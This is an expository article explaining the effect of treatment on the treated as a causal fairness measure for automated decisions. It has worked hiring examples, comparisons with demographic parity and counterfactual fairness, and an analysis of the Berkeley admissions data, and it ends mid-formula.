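# The effect of treatment on the treated as a causal fairness criterion for classifiers

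## What the criterion compares

The effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) is a causal measure that economists have long used to evaluate training programmes and that machine learning researchers now use to test automated decisions for discrimination. Suppose an employer's screening software rejects a woman's job application. She may ask whether it would have accepted her had she been a man. No record can show this, because she applied once, as a woman. But the question can sometimes be answered for all the women who applied, taken as a group. The ETT is the share of these women whom the software accepted, minus the share of them it would have accepted had they been men. The fairness criterion requires this difference to be zero.

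The name comes from medicine and programme evaluation, where the treatment is a drug or a course and the treated are the people who took it. In the fairness criterion, the "treatment" is membership of a group and the "treated" are its members.

The screening software is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes. Its output Ŷ is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Y without the hat is a person's decision or a real outcome. The sensitive attribute A is the characteristic whose influence on the decision is in question, here sex. The value a1 stands for women, the group under study, and a0 stands for men, the comparison value.

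Researchers use a causal graph to define what "had she been a man" means. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. One arrow might run from sex directly to the hiring decision, and another from sex to work experience, which has its own arrow to the decision. Experience is then a mediator, because sex influences it and it influences the decision. A confounder is a variable that influences both the sensitive attribute, here sex, and the decision. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes, which means deleting every arrow that points into it on the graph. The counterfactual outcome Ŷ_a0 is the decision a person would have received had an intervention set the attribute to a0. Each applicant thus has two potential decisions, one as a woman and one as a man, but the employer's records contain only one of them.

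### Three differences in acceptance rates

The simplest comparison needs no causal graph. The parity gap, also called total variation, is

P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0),

the share of women accepted minus the share of men accepted. Each rate averages over different people. Demographic parity requires the gap to be zero, or, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) puts the condition, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, object that the gap is insensitive to the mechanism that generated the data. The men and women who apply may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the effect of sex on anything.

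The total effect, or average treatment effect, is

P(Ŷ_a1=1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1).

The total effect covers all applicants, men and women together. It is the acceptance rate if all of them had been women, minus the rate if all of them had been men.

The ETT keeps to the women:

P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1).

The observed rate and the counterfactual rate both average over the same people, the women who applied.

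An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply. Of the women, 80 are under forty and 20 are older; of the men, 20 are under forty and 80 are older. The software accepts 30% of the younger women, 50% of the younger men, and 60% of the older applicants of either sex. Assume too that, within each age group, any other relevant differences between the men and women result from their sex.

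The software then accepts 36 women (24 younger and 12 older) and 58 men (10 younger and 48 older). If the 100 women had been men, it would have accepted 40 of the 80 younger ones and the same 12 older ones, 52 in total.

| Measure | Whom it averages over | Rate as women | Rate as men | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 100 women, then 100 men | 36% | 58% | −22 |
| Total effect | all 200 applicants | 45% | 55% | −10 |
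| ETT | the 100 women | 36% | 52% | −16 |

The total effect is smaller than the ETT because the software penalises only young women, and most of the men are older. Being women lowered the women's scores by 16 points on average and would have lowered the men's by 4, and the average over both groups is 10. A regulator who asks what would happen if everyone were of one sex or the other wants the total effect. The ETT better fits the rejected applicant's complaint, which is about what happened to women who applied.

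The remaining six points of the parity gap arise because the women are younger on average and the software favors older applicants of both sexes. The women would therefore have trailed by this much even if they had been men. This difference, 52% minus 58%, is the spurious gap. Age is a confounder here because it is associated with sex among the applicants but is not an effect of it. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) similarly write the parity gap as the total effect plus a difference in spurious effects between the groups.

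When sex affects the outcome through mediators, "had she been a man" has two readings. On a causal graph, an intervention on sex also changes the variables downstream of it. If some women have less experience because they are women, they would have had more as men, and the ETT includes the effect of that difference on their outcomes. Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, instead compare women with the same individuals had their gender been different "with all other attributes remaining unchanged". If experience is among those attributes, its contribution is excluded, and what remains is closer to the direct effect, the part of an effect that does not pass through mediators. Two researchers can therefore report an ETT from the same data and mean different things by it, depending on which variables they held fixed. In the example with age, the two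 readings agree because changing sex would not change age.

The ETT is also an average, and averages can hide things. Suppose the software rejects ten women who would have got through as men and accepts ten others who would not have. The ETT is zero, although sex decided twenty cases. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set a stricter standard, under which a decision is fair to an individual if it would be the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different group. Makhlouf and colleagues describe this counterfactual fairness as a fine-grained variant of the ETT. The equation is the same, but it has to hold separately for women with every possible set of characteristics x:

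P(Ŷ_a0=1 | x, a1) = P(Ŷ=1 | x, a1).

### Consistency and its two uses

The formula for the ETT contains one counterfactual probability and one ordinary one. The second is ordinary because of consistency, the rule that a person's outcome under the attribute value they actually have is the outcome observed.

Written as a contrast between two imagined interventions, the ETT is

P(Ŷ_a1=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1).

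Take the half with a1 in both places, and take one woman. Ŷ_a1 is the decision she would receive if an intervention made her a woman. She is one already, so the intervention changes nothing and the decision is the one in her file. The same holds for every other woman who applied, and so for the share of them accepted:

P(Ŷ_a1=1 | a1) = P(Ŷ=1 | a1).

In the example this is the 36%, which can be found by counting. The rule does not help with the other half. Ŷ_a0 is the decision a woman would have received had she been a man, and no woman's file contains it. More data of the same kind would not help, because this decision would be missing for every additional woman who applies.

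Researchers disagree about whether consistency is an assumption or a theorem. Khademi and colleagues list it as an assumption and call it natural. In *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl replies to authors who regard the rule as an assumption that excludes side-effects of a treatment on the outcome. Pearl argues that it is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals and needs no alteration, even when a treatment comes in versions with different side-effects. The dispute does not affect how the ETT is calculated, nor does it settle the separate objection that changing a person's sex or race is too ill-defined an intervention to reason about.

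Consistency comes in again when a researcher tries to fill the blank. The 52% in the example rests on the acceptance rate of younger men, 50%, standing in for the rate at which the software would have accepted younger women had they been men. To see what that substitution involves, let z stand for the characteristics on which men and women are compared, here the age band. The counterfactual rate for women is an average over age bands, weighted by how many women fall into each:

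P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = Σ_z P(Ŷ_a0=1 | z, a1) · P(z | a1).

Next comes a real assumption. Among people in the same age band, those who are in fact women would have fared as men just as those who are in fact men do:

P(Ŷ_a0=1 | z, a1) = P(Ŷ_a0=1 | z, a0).

The right-hand side is still a counterfactual expression, though a harmless one, since it concerns the decisions that men would receive as men. Consistency, applied this time to the men, turns it into the rate in the files, P(Ŷ=1 | z, a0). Put together, the steps give

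P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = Σ_z P(Ŷ=1 | z, a0) · P(z | a1).

Every quantity on the right side of the formula is observable. In the example, the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, the average of men's acceptance rates weighted by women's ages. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2009) proves the formula from the causal graph instead. The proof requires z to satisfy the backdoor criterion, which means that z must block every path between attribute and outcome that starts with an arrow into the attribute, and must contain nothing that the attribute influences.

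Without the second use of consistency, the men's files could not help answer the question about the women. But the argument depends most on the assumption in the middle step, which researchers call unconfoundedness or ignorability. If the younger men had better references than the younger women, for reasons unconnected with sex, and the files did not record references, 50% would be too high for the women and the ETT would come out too negative. Khademi and colleagues concede that observational data alone can neither verify nor refute this assumption. The method also needs men in every age band where there are women, since otherwise there is no male rate to use for those women.

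Their procedure for pay applies the same logic to each person. They match each woman to the man closest to her in the recorded characteristics and use his salary as the salary she would have had as a man. By consistency, his salary is his own outcome as a man, but they have to assume that she would have earned the same.

Where the attribute has only two values, Shpitser and Pearl point out a shortcut through the total effect. The acceptance rate if everyone were a man is a weighted average of the women's counterfactual rate and the men's observed rate:

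P(Ŷ_a0=1) = P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) · P(a1) + P(Ŷ=1 | a0) · P(a0).

Half the applicants are women, so 55% is the average of 52% and 58%. A researcher who knows the 55%, the 58% and the proportion of women can solve for the 52%. So when the attribute has two values, a researcher who can work out the rate for everyone as men can also work out the ETT. When it has three or more, as in most classifications of race, the equation has more than one unknown and can't be solved this way. Shpitser and Pearl give a causal graph in which the data are enough to compute the effect of setting the attribute for everyone, but not its effect on those who have a particular value.

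### From training programmes to classifiers

The quantity entered economics through the evaluation of job training. Heckman (2020), in *Randomization and Social Policy Evaluation Revisited*, a reissue of a 1992 paper with a new preface, lists the questions an evaluator might ask about such a programme. The question that gets the most attention is "What is the effect of training on the trained?" The answer, minus costs, is the programme's net benefit for the people who went through it. Heckman distinguishes this effect from the effect of training on randomly assigned trainees, which would matter more if a government made training compulsory for a whole population.

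In Heckman's notation, D = 1 marks a participant, Y1 is a person's outcome with training, and Y0 is the outcome without it. The effect on the trained is E(Y1 − Y0 | D=1), where E stands for the average, and the effect on the population is E(Y1 − Y0). The set-up assumes consistency, which means that the observed outcome is Y1 for those who took part and Y0 for those who did not. Six years after the original paper, Heckman, Ichimura and Todd (1998), in *Matching as an Econometric Evaluation Estimator*, called the effect on the treated, for people with given characteristics, "the widely-used evaluation parameter".

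Simply comparing trainees with non-trainees has the same problem as the parity gap. In the American scheme that Heckman describes, the government paid training centres partly according to the wages their trainees went on to earn, so managers had a reason to pick applicants who were likely to find good jobs. A raw comparison would count the trainees' existing advantage as an effect of the course. Formally, E(Y1 − Y0 | D=1) generally differs from E(Y1 | D=1) − E(Y0 | D=0), just as the ETT generally differs from the parity gap.

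A training programme can randomly turn away some of the applicants it has accepted and compare their average outcomes with those of the applicants it trains. The difference is the effect on the trained if the lottery does not change who applies or whom the training centres accept. Heckman doubts that condition, since people and centres may behave differently once they know that places are assigned by lottery. Nobody can assign sex or race at random, so a researcher who wants to estimate the ETT from hiring records has to rely on a causal graph or on comparisons between similar people.

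Shpitser and Pearl, who credit the term "effect of treatment on the treated" (ETT) to Heckman's 1992 paper, expressed the quantity in terms of causal graphs. In their first example, a patient who has gone through a painful course of serum wonders what the chances of recovery would have been at a lower dose. In their second, a policy maker who is thinking of closing a training programme wants to know what its graduates would have earned without it. An average over the whole population answers neither question, because the people who took the serum or the training differ from the wider population in their needs and dispositions. Shpitser and Pearl suggest that the ETT measures whether someone should regret having taken an action.

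The main concern is identification, which means expressing a counterfactual quantity in terms of observable data, given stated causal assumptions. For a single treatment, this is possible if and only if no chain of hidden common causes links the treatment to something it directly influences on the way to the outcome. A researcher can check this condition on the causal graph before looking at any data, though the answer depends on the graph being correct.

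Researchers applied the ETT to fairness by putting a sensitive attribute in place of the treatment. Khademi and colleagues proposed judging whether a decision is discriminatory by asking whether the protected attribute has a causal effect on it. Most causal definitions of fairness at the time concerned individuals, so they defined two measures for groups. A decision rule is "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if the total effect is zero, and "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT) if the effect is zero on average among the members of one group. FACT is the same as the ETT criterion. They tested both measures on census incomes and New York police stops, and found that the two can disagree.

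A year later, Makhlouf and colleagues listed the ETT in their survey of fairness notions as "the simplest fairness notion using counterfactuals". A companion survey by the same three authors, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), equates FACE with the average treatment effect and FACT with the average treatment effect on the treated, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the ETT. In work on recommendation systems, *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) also introduces the ETT as the most basic fairness notion under counterfactuals.

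### Signs and labels

Papers define the effect of treatment on the treated differently, so their figures cannot be compared without checking the formula. Some subtract the counterfactual rate from the observed one and others do the reverse, so the same disadvantage can appear as a negative or a positive number. One uses the term for the counterfactual rate alone. The group labels also vary. Women are a0 in one of the two surveys from 2020 and a1 in the other, while *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) labels the group under study ā and the comparison value a.

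| Source | What "ETT" or its equivalent stands for | How to convert it to observed minus counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Heckman | trainees' outcome with training minus their outcome without | no change |
| Khademi and colleagues | observed minus counterfactual | no change |
| *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* | observed minus counterfactual, women as a1 | no change |
| Makhlouf and colleagues, *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* | counterfactual minus observed, women as a0 | reverse the sign, swap the labels |
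| *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* | counterfactual minus observed, group under study as ā | reverse the sign, relabel |
| Shpitser and Pearl | the counterfactual rate alone | subtract it from the observed rate |

Labels can even change within one paper. In an example about dismissing teachers, *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* first uses 0 for teachers whose pupils start at a low level, but some pages later uses a0 for teachers whose pupils start at a high level.

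From here on, a1 is the group under study, a0 is the comparison value, and the ETT is the observed rate minus the counterfactual rate for a1. Figures from sources that use another convention have been converted to this one. For a desirable decision, such as a job offer, a negative ETT means that the group does worse than it would have with the other attribute value. For an undesirable decision, such as dismissal or a high risk score, a positive ETT means the same thing.

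## A hiring example with 24 applicants

In real records the counterfactual decision is always missing, so nobody can check an estimate of the ETT against the true value. An invented dataset can include it. For *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, Makhlouf and colleagues made up 24 job applications, 12 from women and 12 from men. For each one they supplied the decision of an automated hiring system and the decision the applicant would have received had their sex been different. Some of the jobs have flexible hours and others fixed hours. In the table below, applicants with identical entries share a row.

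| Applicants | Sex | Job type | Actual decision | Decision had their sex been different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | flexible | hire | hire |
| 2 | woman | flexible | hire | reject |
| 3 | woman | flexible | reject | hire |
| 4–8 | woman | flexible | reject | reject |
| 9, 10 | woman | fixed | hire | hire |
| 11 | woman | fixed | hire | reject |
| 12 | woman | fixed | reject | reject |
| 13 | man | flexible | hire | hire |
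| 14 | man | flexible | reject | hire |
| 15, 16 | man | flexible | reject | reject |
| 17–20 | man | fixed | hire | hire |
| 21 | man | fixed | reject | hire |
| 22–24 | man | fixed | reject | reject |

The system hires five women (1, 2, 9, 10 and 11) and five men (13 and 17 to 20). The parity gap is 5/12 − 5/12 = 0, so the system satisfies demographic parity. But if the women had been men, the system would have hired only four of them (1, 3, 9 and 10). The ETT is therefore 5/12 − 4/12 = +1/12. A job offer is desirable, so the positive sign means the women did slightly better than they would have as men.

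The men would also have done better as women. The system would have hired seven of them, the actual five plus applicants 14 and 21. Their rate as women minus their rate as men is 7/12 − 5/12 = +1/6. The total effect covers all 24 applicants. As women, 12 of them would get jobs (five women and seven men), and as men, 9 would (four women and five men), so the total effect is 12/24 − 9/24 = 1/8. This is the average of the effects on the two groups, weighted by their size:

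1/2 × 1/12 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/8.

With 12 women, an ETT of 1/12 corresponds to a difference of one person, which could easily be due to chance in real records. The example treats the 24 applicants as the whole population so that the arithmetic is exact.

### Splitting the parity gap

A parity gap of zero can coexist with a positive ETT because the gap has two parts. To see them, subtract the women's counterfactual rate from the parity gap and add it back:

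P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0) = [P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1)] + [P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0)].

The first bracket is the ETT and the second is the spurious gap. By consistency, the men's observed rate is their rate as men, so the spurious gap compares two different sets of people under the same value of the attribute. In the example it is 4/12 − 5/12 = −1/12, and the equation reads

0 = 1/12 − 1/12.

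The equation follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any causal graph. Estimating its two parts requires causal assumptions only when the counterfactual column is missing.

The spurious gap comes from the jobs that people applied for.

| Job type | Women who applied | Women hired | Men who applied | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 8 | 2 (1/4) | 4 | 1 (1/4) |
| Fixed | 4 | 3 (3/4) | 8 | 4 (1/2) |

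Flexible jobs are harder to get, and two thirds of the women applied for them, compared with one third of the men. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) uses a similar decomposition and describes the spurious part as the difference that would remain "even under identical treatment" because the groups come from different strata of the confounder. In this example, if the system treated everyone as a man, it would hire four women and five men.

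The same figure follows from the rates by job type. Write c for the job type, take the men's hiring rate in each type, and multiply it by the difference between the share of women and the share of men who applied for that type:

Σ_c P(Ŷ=1 | a0, c) · [P(c | a1) − P(c | a0)] = 1/4 × (2/3 − 1/3) + 1/2 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/12.

The gap can also be split by subtracting and adding 7/12, the rate the men would have had if they were women. This gives 0 = −1/6 + 1/6, where the positive term is the effect of sex on the men. How much of a gap is due to sex therefore depends on whose sex is changed. The first split fits a complaint about how the system treated the women who applied.

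The equation also shows that a system can meet both demographic parity and the ETT criterion only if the spurious gap is zero. This system has no parity gap, but an employer who removed the effect of sex from it by treating every applicant as a man would create a gap of −1/12.

### Recovering the missing column

A real employer would have everything in the first table except the last column. The adjustment formula from the previous section, with job type in place of age, fills in the women's rate as men:

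P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = Σ_c P(Ŷ=1 | a0, c) · P(c | a1) = 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3.

This is the 4/12 in the supplied column. Reweighting the men to match the women's mix of job applications gives the same result. Each man who applied for a flexible job counts twice, because eight women and four men applied for those jobs, and each man who applied for a fixed job counts half. The five hired men, one in a flexible job and four in fixed jobs, then count as 2 + 4 × 1/2 = 4 out of 12.

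The formula works only if job type is a confounder, or at least not an effect of sex. This is debatable even in the invented example, because Makhlouf and colleagues explain that most of the women choose flexible jobs "for family reasons". If sex influences the choice, job type is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. The same problem arises with the Berkeley admissions data.

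There must also be no other, hidden confounder, so that the men's hiring rates can stand in for the rates the women would have had as men. The supplied column lets us check this substitution here. Had the women been men, the system would have hired two of the eight in flexible jobs and two of the four in fixed jobs, which match the men's rates of 1/4 and 1/2.

The reverse assumption, that the women's hiring rates match the rates the men would have had as women, is false in this table. If it were true, the system would have hired one of the four men in flexible jobs and six of the eight in fixed jobs had they been women. The supplied column shows two and five. Both pairs add up to seven, so the errors cancel and the total effect still comes out as 1/8. Makhlouf and colleagues get that figure by weighting the observed decisions, and call it "a perfect estimation". The same method applied to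 flexible jobs alone would give an effect of zero, but the true average over those 12 applicants is 1/12. The ETT for women avoids this problem because it never uses the women's records to predict what would have happened to the men. The survey states the textbook version of ignorability, which covers both potential decisions, but the ETT needs only the part about decisions as a man.

As with the age bands, estimating the ETT requires male applicants in every job type for which women applied. Estimating the total effect also requires female applicants in every job type for which men applied.

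Makhlouf and colleagues add that the decision on one candidate must not depend on the decisions on the others. Hiring often violates this condition. If the employer had exactly ten vacancies, changing one woman into a man and rejecting him would free a place for another applicant, so each applicant's counterfactual decision would depend on whether the other applicants had changed sex too.

### Applicants 2, 3 and 11

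The supplied column gives more information than the four hires that the formula recovers. Applicants 2 and 11 got jobs that they would not have got as men. Applicant 3 was rejected but would have got a job as a man. Sex made no difference to the outcomes of the other nine women. The three nonzero effects are +1, +1 and −1, so the ETT across the 12 women is 1/12. It is positive even though the system rejected one of them because she was a woman. The effects for applicants 2 and 3 cancel within flexible jobs, so the entire ETT comes from the fixed jobs.

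Kusner and colleagues object to fairness criteria based on average effects for this reason. Their own criterion, counterfactual fairness, applies to both sexes. For women it requires that, for every set of characteristics x,

P(Ŷ=1 | x, a1) = P(Ŷ_a0=1 | x, a1).

Counterfactual fairness implies an ETT of zero. Multiply both sides by P(x | a1), the share of women who have characteristics x, and add up over all x. The left side becomes the women's observed rate and the right side their counterfactual rate:

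P(Ŷ=1 | a1) = P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1).

The converse is false. Without applicant 2, the system hires four of the remaining 11 women and would have hired four of them if they had been men, so the ETT is zero. But in flexible jobs the rates are 1/7 as women and 2/7 as men, and in fixed jobs they are 3/4 and 2/4. The equation therefore fails for both values of x, even though the one hire women lose in flexible jobs is offset by the one they gain in fixed jobs.

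Leaving out applicant 11 instead shows an ambiguity in the definition. The ETT is again zero, and the two rates are also equal within each job type. If job type is the only characteristic in x, the decisions on these women satisfy the equation, although applicants 2 and 3 would still have received different decisions as men. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, find three readings of the original definition. Two are equivalent and concern each individual, so applicants 2 and 3 would count as violations. They would not count under the third, which compares average rates among people who share recorded characteristics. Kusner and colleagues stress that they mean the criterion to apply to individuals.

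The criteria differ in how narrowly they define the group they average over. *PC-Fairness* (2019) writes the total effect and counterfactual fairness as the same contrast. The total effect averages it over everyone, while counterfactual fairness averages it over people with a given attribute value and given characteristics. The ETT lies between them because it fixes only the attribute value.

Narrower criteria detect more, but they are harder to test. The records in the example show that the system would have hired four of the women if they had been men, two for each type of job, but not which four. In flexible jobs, the two could be the women it hired or two of the six it rejected. In fixed jobs, the two might or might not include applicant 12. The number of women rejected only because they were women could therefore be anything from zero to three, with the same records and the same ETT.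 In the supplied column it is one. *Causal Fairness Analysis* gives a general version of this result. Under the standard graph that Plečko and Bareinboim use, data can determine the ETT and the effects within each stratum of the confounders, but not the effects on individuals, except in special cases such as when sex has no path to the decision.

Kusner and colleagues make stronger assumptions so that they can draw conclusions about individuals. They specify equations for how each variable arises, including unrecorded background factors. They infer a person's background factors from the records, change the attribute in the equations, and recompute everything that depends on it. They tried this on data from 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex had affected the students' earlier grades and entrance test scores, so they assumed a hidden variable,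 the student's knowledge, estimated it, and used it alone for the prediction. The typical error rose to 0.929, from 0.873 for a model that used race, sex and all the scores. The assumptions are a bigger drawback than the added error. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations.

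### Counterfactual fairness and gaps between groups

If a system is counterfactually fair, its ETT is zero, and any parity gap it has must be spurious. Without confounding there is no spurious gap, so the system also satisfies demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves this implication for a model of university admissions without confounders.

The implication fails when there is a confounder. Suppose the hiring system ignored sex and randomly hired a quarter of the applicants for flexible jobs and half of those for fixed jobs. Kusner and colleagues prove that any decision based only on variables that the attribute does not influence is counterfactually fair, so this system meets their criterion if sex does not affect job type. On average, it would still hire a third of the women and 5/12 of the men. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025)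 likewise notes that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee group fairness.

Under the lottery, a woman would have had the same chance had she been a man, but a new draw might have given a different result. In a supplement to their paper, Kusner and colleagues consider a stricter criterion that requires the decision itself to be the same. They decide against it, partly because it is unclear whether independent randomness of this sort is unfair.

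Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the relation between individual and group criteria on photographs of faces. They used an image-editing model to change visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline, without changing the rest of the photograph. Human annotators discarded the bad edits, which left 230 edited images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 144 from another collection, LFW. One classifier predicted whether the person in a CelebA photograph had blond hair, and another predicted whether the person in an LFW photograph was smiling.

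They measured individual fairness by how often a classifier's answer changed when the sex of the person in the photograph changed. They measured group fairness with equalized odds, which requires the classifier to give each answer equally often for both sexes among photographs with the same correct answer. They then compared ordinary training with a method that penalises a classifier for treating a photograph and its edited version differently.

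| CelebA classifier | Answers that change with sex | Gap in equalized odds | Answers that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.26% | 47.10 points | 15.27% |
| Penalty for treating the two versions differently | 2.53% | 51.01 points | 20.37% |
| Method proposed by Jung and colleagues | 4.44% | 13.23 points | 10.85% |

The penalty made the classifier much fairer by the individual measure and slightly worse by the group measure. The same happened on LFW, where the share of changed answers fell from 18.06% to 9.20% and the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) had earlier linked the individual criterion to several group criteria, but the links depend on the causal graph. Jung and colleagues argue that photographs violate the conditions needed for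 these links because they contain features correlated with sex but not caused by it.

Their example is hair length, which plays the same role here as job type in the hiring table. Editing a face to look male doesn't change the length of the hair. A classifier can learn to ignore the edited features and rely more on hair length, and the last column of the table suggests that this happened. Jung and colleagues also prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's sensitivity to such features sets an upper limit on its gap in equalized odds. Their method trains a new classifier to match the average of an ordinarily trained classifier's outputs for the two versions of each photograph. This reduced the reliance on hair length and removed most of the group gap, while accuracy fell from 95.53% to 93.08%.

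This is consistent with the proof that counterfactual fairness implies a zero ETT. Equalized odds, like the parity gap, compares different people, and differences in hair length can produce a gap between them. If a classifier's answers never changed when the sex in a photograph did, its ETT on those photographs would be zero however much it relied on hair. But this assumes that sex does not cause hair length. Someone who thinks that women wear their hair longer because they are women would want the hair shortened too when a woman's photograph is edited to show a man, and might then find the same classifier unfair by both counterfactual fairness and the ETT.

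## Berkeley admissions and teacher dismissals

The ETT can change completely depending on whether sex influenced a variable such as job type or hair length, and records of those variables do not show whether it did. The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley. In the fall of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to its 101 departments, which admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women, a parity gap of −9.6 percentage points.

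In a 1975 paper, Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the decisions and found no pattern of discrimination by the admissions committees. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of all applications. The overall rates in the last row come from *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, the R Documentation page for the copy of the data included with the statistical software.

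| Department | Women who applied | Men who applied | Women's admission rate | Men's admission rate | Women's rate minus men's, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 108 | 825 | 82% | 62% | +20 |
| B | 25 | 560 | 68% | 63% | +5 |
| C | 593 | 325 | 34% | 37% | −3 |
| D | 375 | 417 | 35% | 33% | +2 |
| E | 393 | 191 | 24% | 28% | −4 |
| F | 341 | 373 | 7% | 6% | +1 |
| All six | 1,835 | 2,691 | 30.4% | 44.5% | −14.1 |

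Four of the six departments admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the women's overall rate was 14 percentage points lower. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because more than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted over 60% of their male applicants, while only 7% of the women applied there. The other women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

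### When nothing causes the attribute

An applicant's sex comes before the choice of department and probably influences it, so department is a mediator. If one of these women had been a man, she might have applied to a different department, and the ETT includes the effect of that change on her chances of admission.

This makes the ETT easy to calculate. The decision a person would receive as a man depends on background factors, such as talent and luck, and on being a man. Suppose that nothing causes a person's actual sex, and that the way people came to be in the data has not linked sex to those background factors. Knowing someone's actual sex then says nothing about how that person would fare as a man, so the women and the men would have the same admission rate as men:

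P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a0).

By consistency, the men's rate as men is their observed rate:

P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = P(Ŷ=1 | a0).

Subtracting both sides from the women's observed rate gives

P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ_a0=1 | a1) = P(Ŷ=1 | a1) − P(Ŷ=1 | a0).

The left side is the ETT and the right side is the parity gap. The total effect has the same value. If women would be admitted at the men's rate had they been men, then that is also the admission rate for all applicants if they were all men. The same argument with the labels swapped shows that all applicants would be admitted at the women's rate if they were all women. The spurious gap is zero.

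On these assumptions, the ETT for women at Berkeley is the whole raw gap, −9.6 points across the university and about −14 in the six largest departments. (The decisions were human, so strictly the formulas should have Y in place of Ŷ.)

The condition about how people came to be in the data is easy to overlook. In the opening screening software example, nothing caused the applicants' sex either, but the parity gap was −22 points and the ETT was −16. The two differed because the women who applied were mostly young and the men mostly older, which linked sex to age in the data.

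Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that such links are common in fairness data. They compare equal counterfactual rates in the two groups to a randomised trial, in which the untreated patients would on average have responded to the treatment as the treated patients did. They find this comparison acceptable for sex in a whole population, because birth sex is close to random, but much less so for race. However, university applicants are not a random sample of the population. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female, so they would have had no college grades with which to apply for further study.

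In their strongest example, a disability halves the hours a person can study. Someone who still earns the grades to apply to law school is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have outperformed most other applicants. The other applicants' admission rate therefore underestimates the rate disabled applicants would have had without the disability. Similarly, if women faced more obstacles than men on the way to graduate school, the women who applied to Berkeley may have been better qualified than the men, in which case their ETT would be more negative than −9.6 points.

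Fawkes and colleagues also work out when the raw gap equals the ETT despite selection into the data. Being male may make people more likely to enter the data, but it must multiply that likelihood by the same factor whatever their other characteristics. For example, the raw gap would still equal the ETT if sexism deterred half of all women from applying, regardless of ability, but not if it mainly deterred weaker candidates.

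### Women at the men's departmental rates

Bickel and his colleagues compared men and women within the same department. To put their comparison in terms of the women alone, keep each woman in the department she chose and apply that department's admission rate for men:

0.62 × 108 + 0.63 × 25 + 0.37 × 593 + 0.33 × 375 + 0.28 × 393 + 0.06 × 341 ≈ 556.

The six departments admitted 557 women. The two rates, 30.3% and 30.4%, are nearly the same, so the direct effect of sex on the women's admission was close to zero. In the corresponding experiment, which Judea Pearl describes, every woman keeps her choice of department but states on the form that she is a man.

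The sum is the adjustment formula with department as z. In the age example, the formula gave the women's full counterfactual rate because sex does not influence age. Here it leaves out any effect of sex on the women's choice of department.

The direct effect can be zero even when individual departments treat the sexes differently, because the differences can cancel out. Department A admitted about 22 more women than it would have at the men's rate. Departments C and E together admitted about 34 fewer, and the other three about 12 more.

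The result also depends on which applicants' department choices are used as weights. Freedman and colleagues weight the departmental rates by all 4,526 applicants and get 39% for men and 43% for women, which suggests a slight bias against men. With the men's choices as weights, about 51% of the men would have been admitted at the women's departmental rates, compared with the 44.5% who actually were. The difference comes mostly from department A, where the admission rate was 20 points higher for women and 825 men applied but only 108 women.

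Comparing applicants within departments requires the assumption that no hidden factor influences both the department people choose and their chances of admission. The ETT does not need this assumption. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that state of residence might be such a factor. For example, a department might admit 50% of in-state men but 40% of in-state women, and 25% of out-of-state men but 20% of out-of-state women. If half of its male applicants and seven eighths of its female applicants are in-state, it admits exactly 37.5% of each sex. The department's figures would look fair, although both in-state and out-of-state women are admitted at lower rates than comparable men. The raw gap would still equal the ETT, because state of residence does not affect a person's sex.

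*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* derives a test that allows for such hidden factors. If sex has no direct effect on admission, every department d must satisfy

max_s P(d, admitted | s) + max_s P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1,

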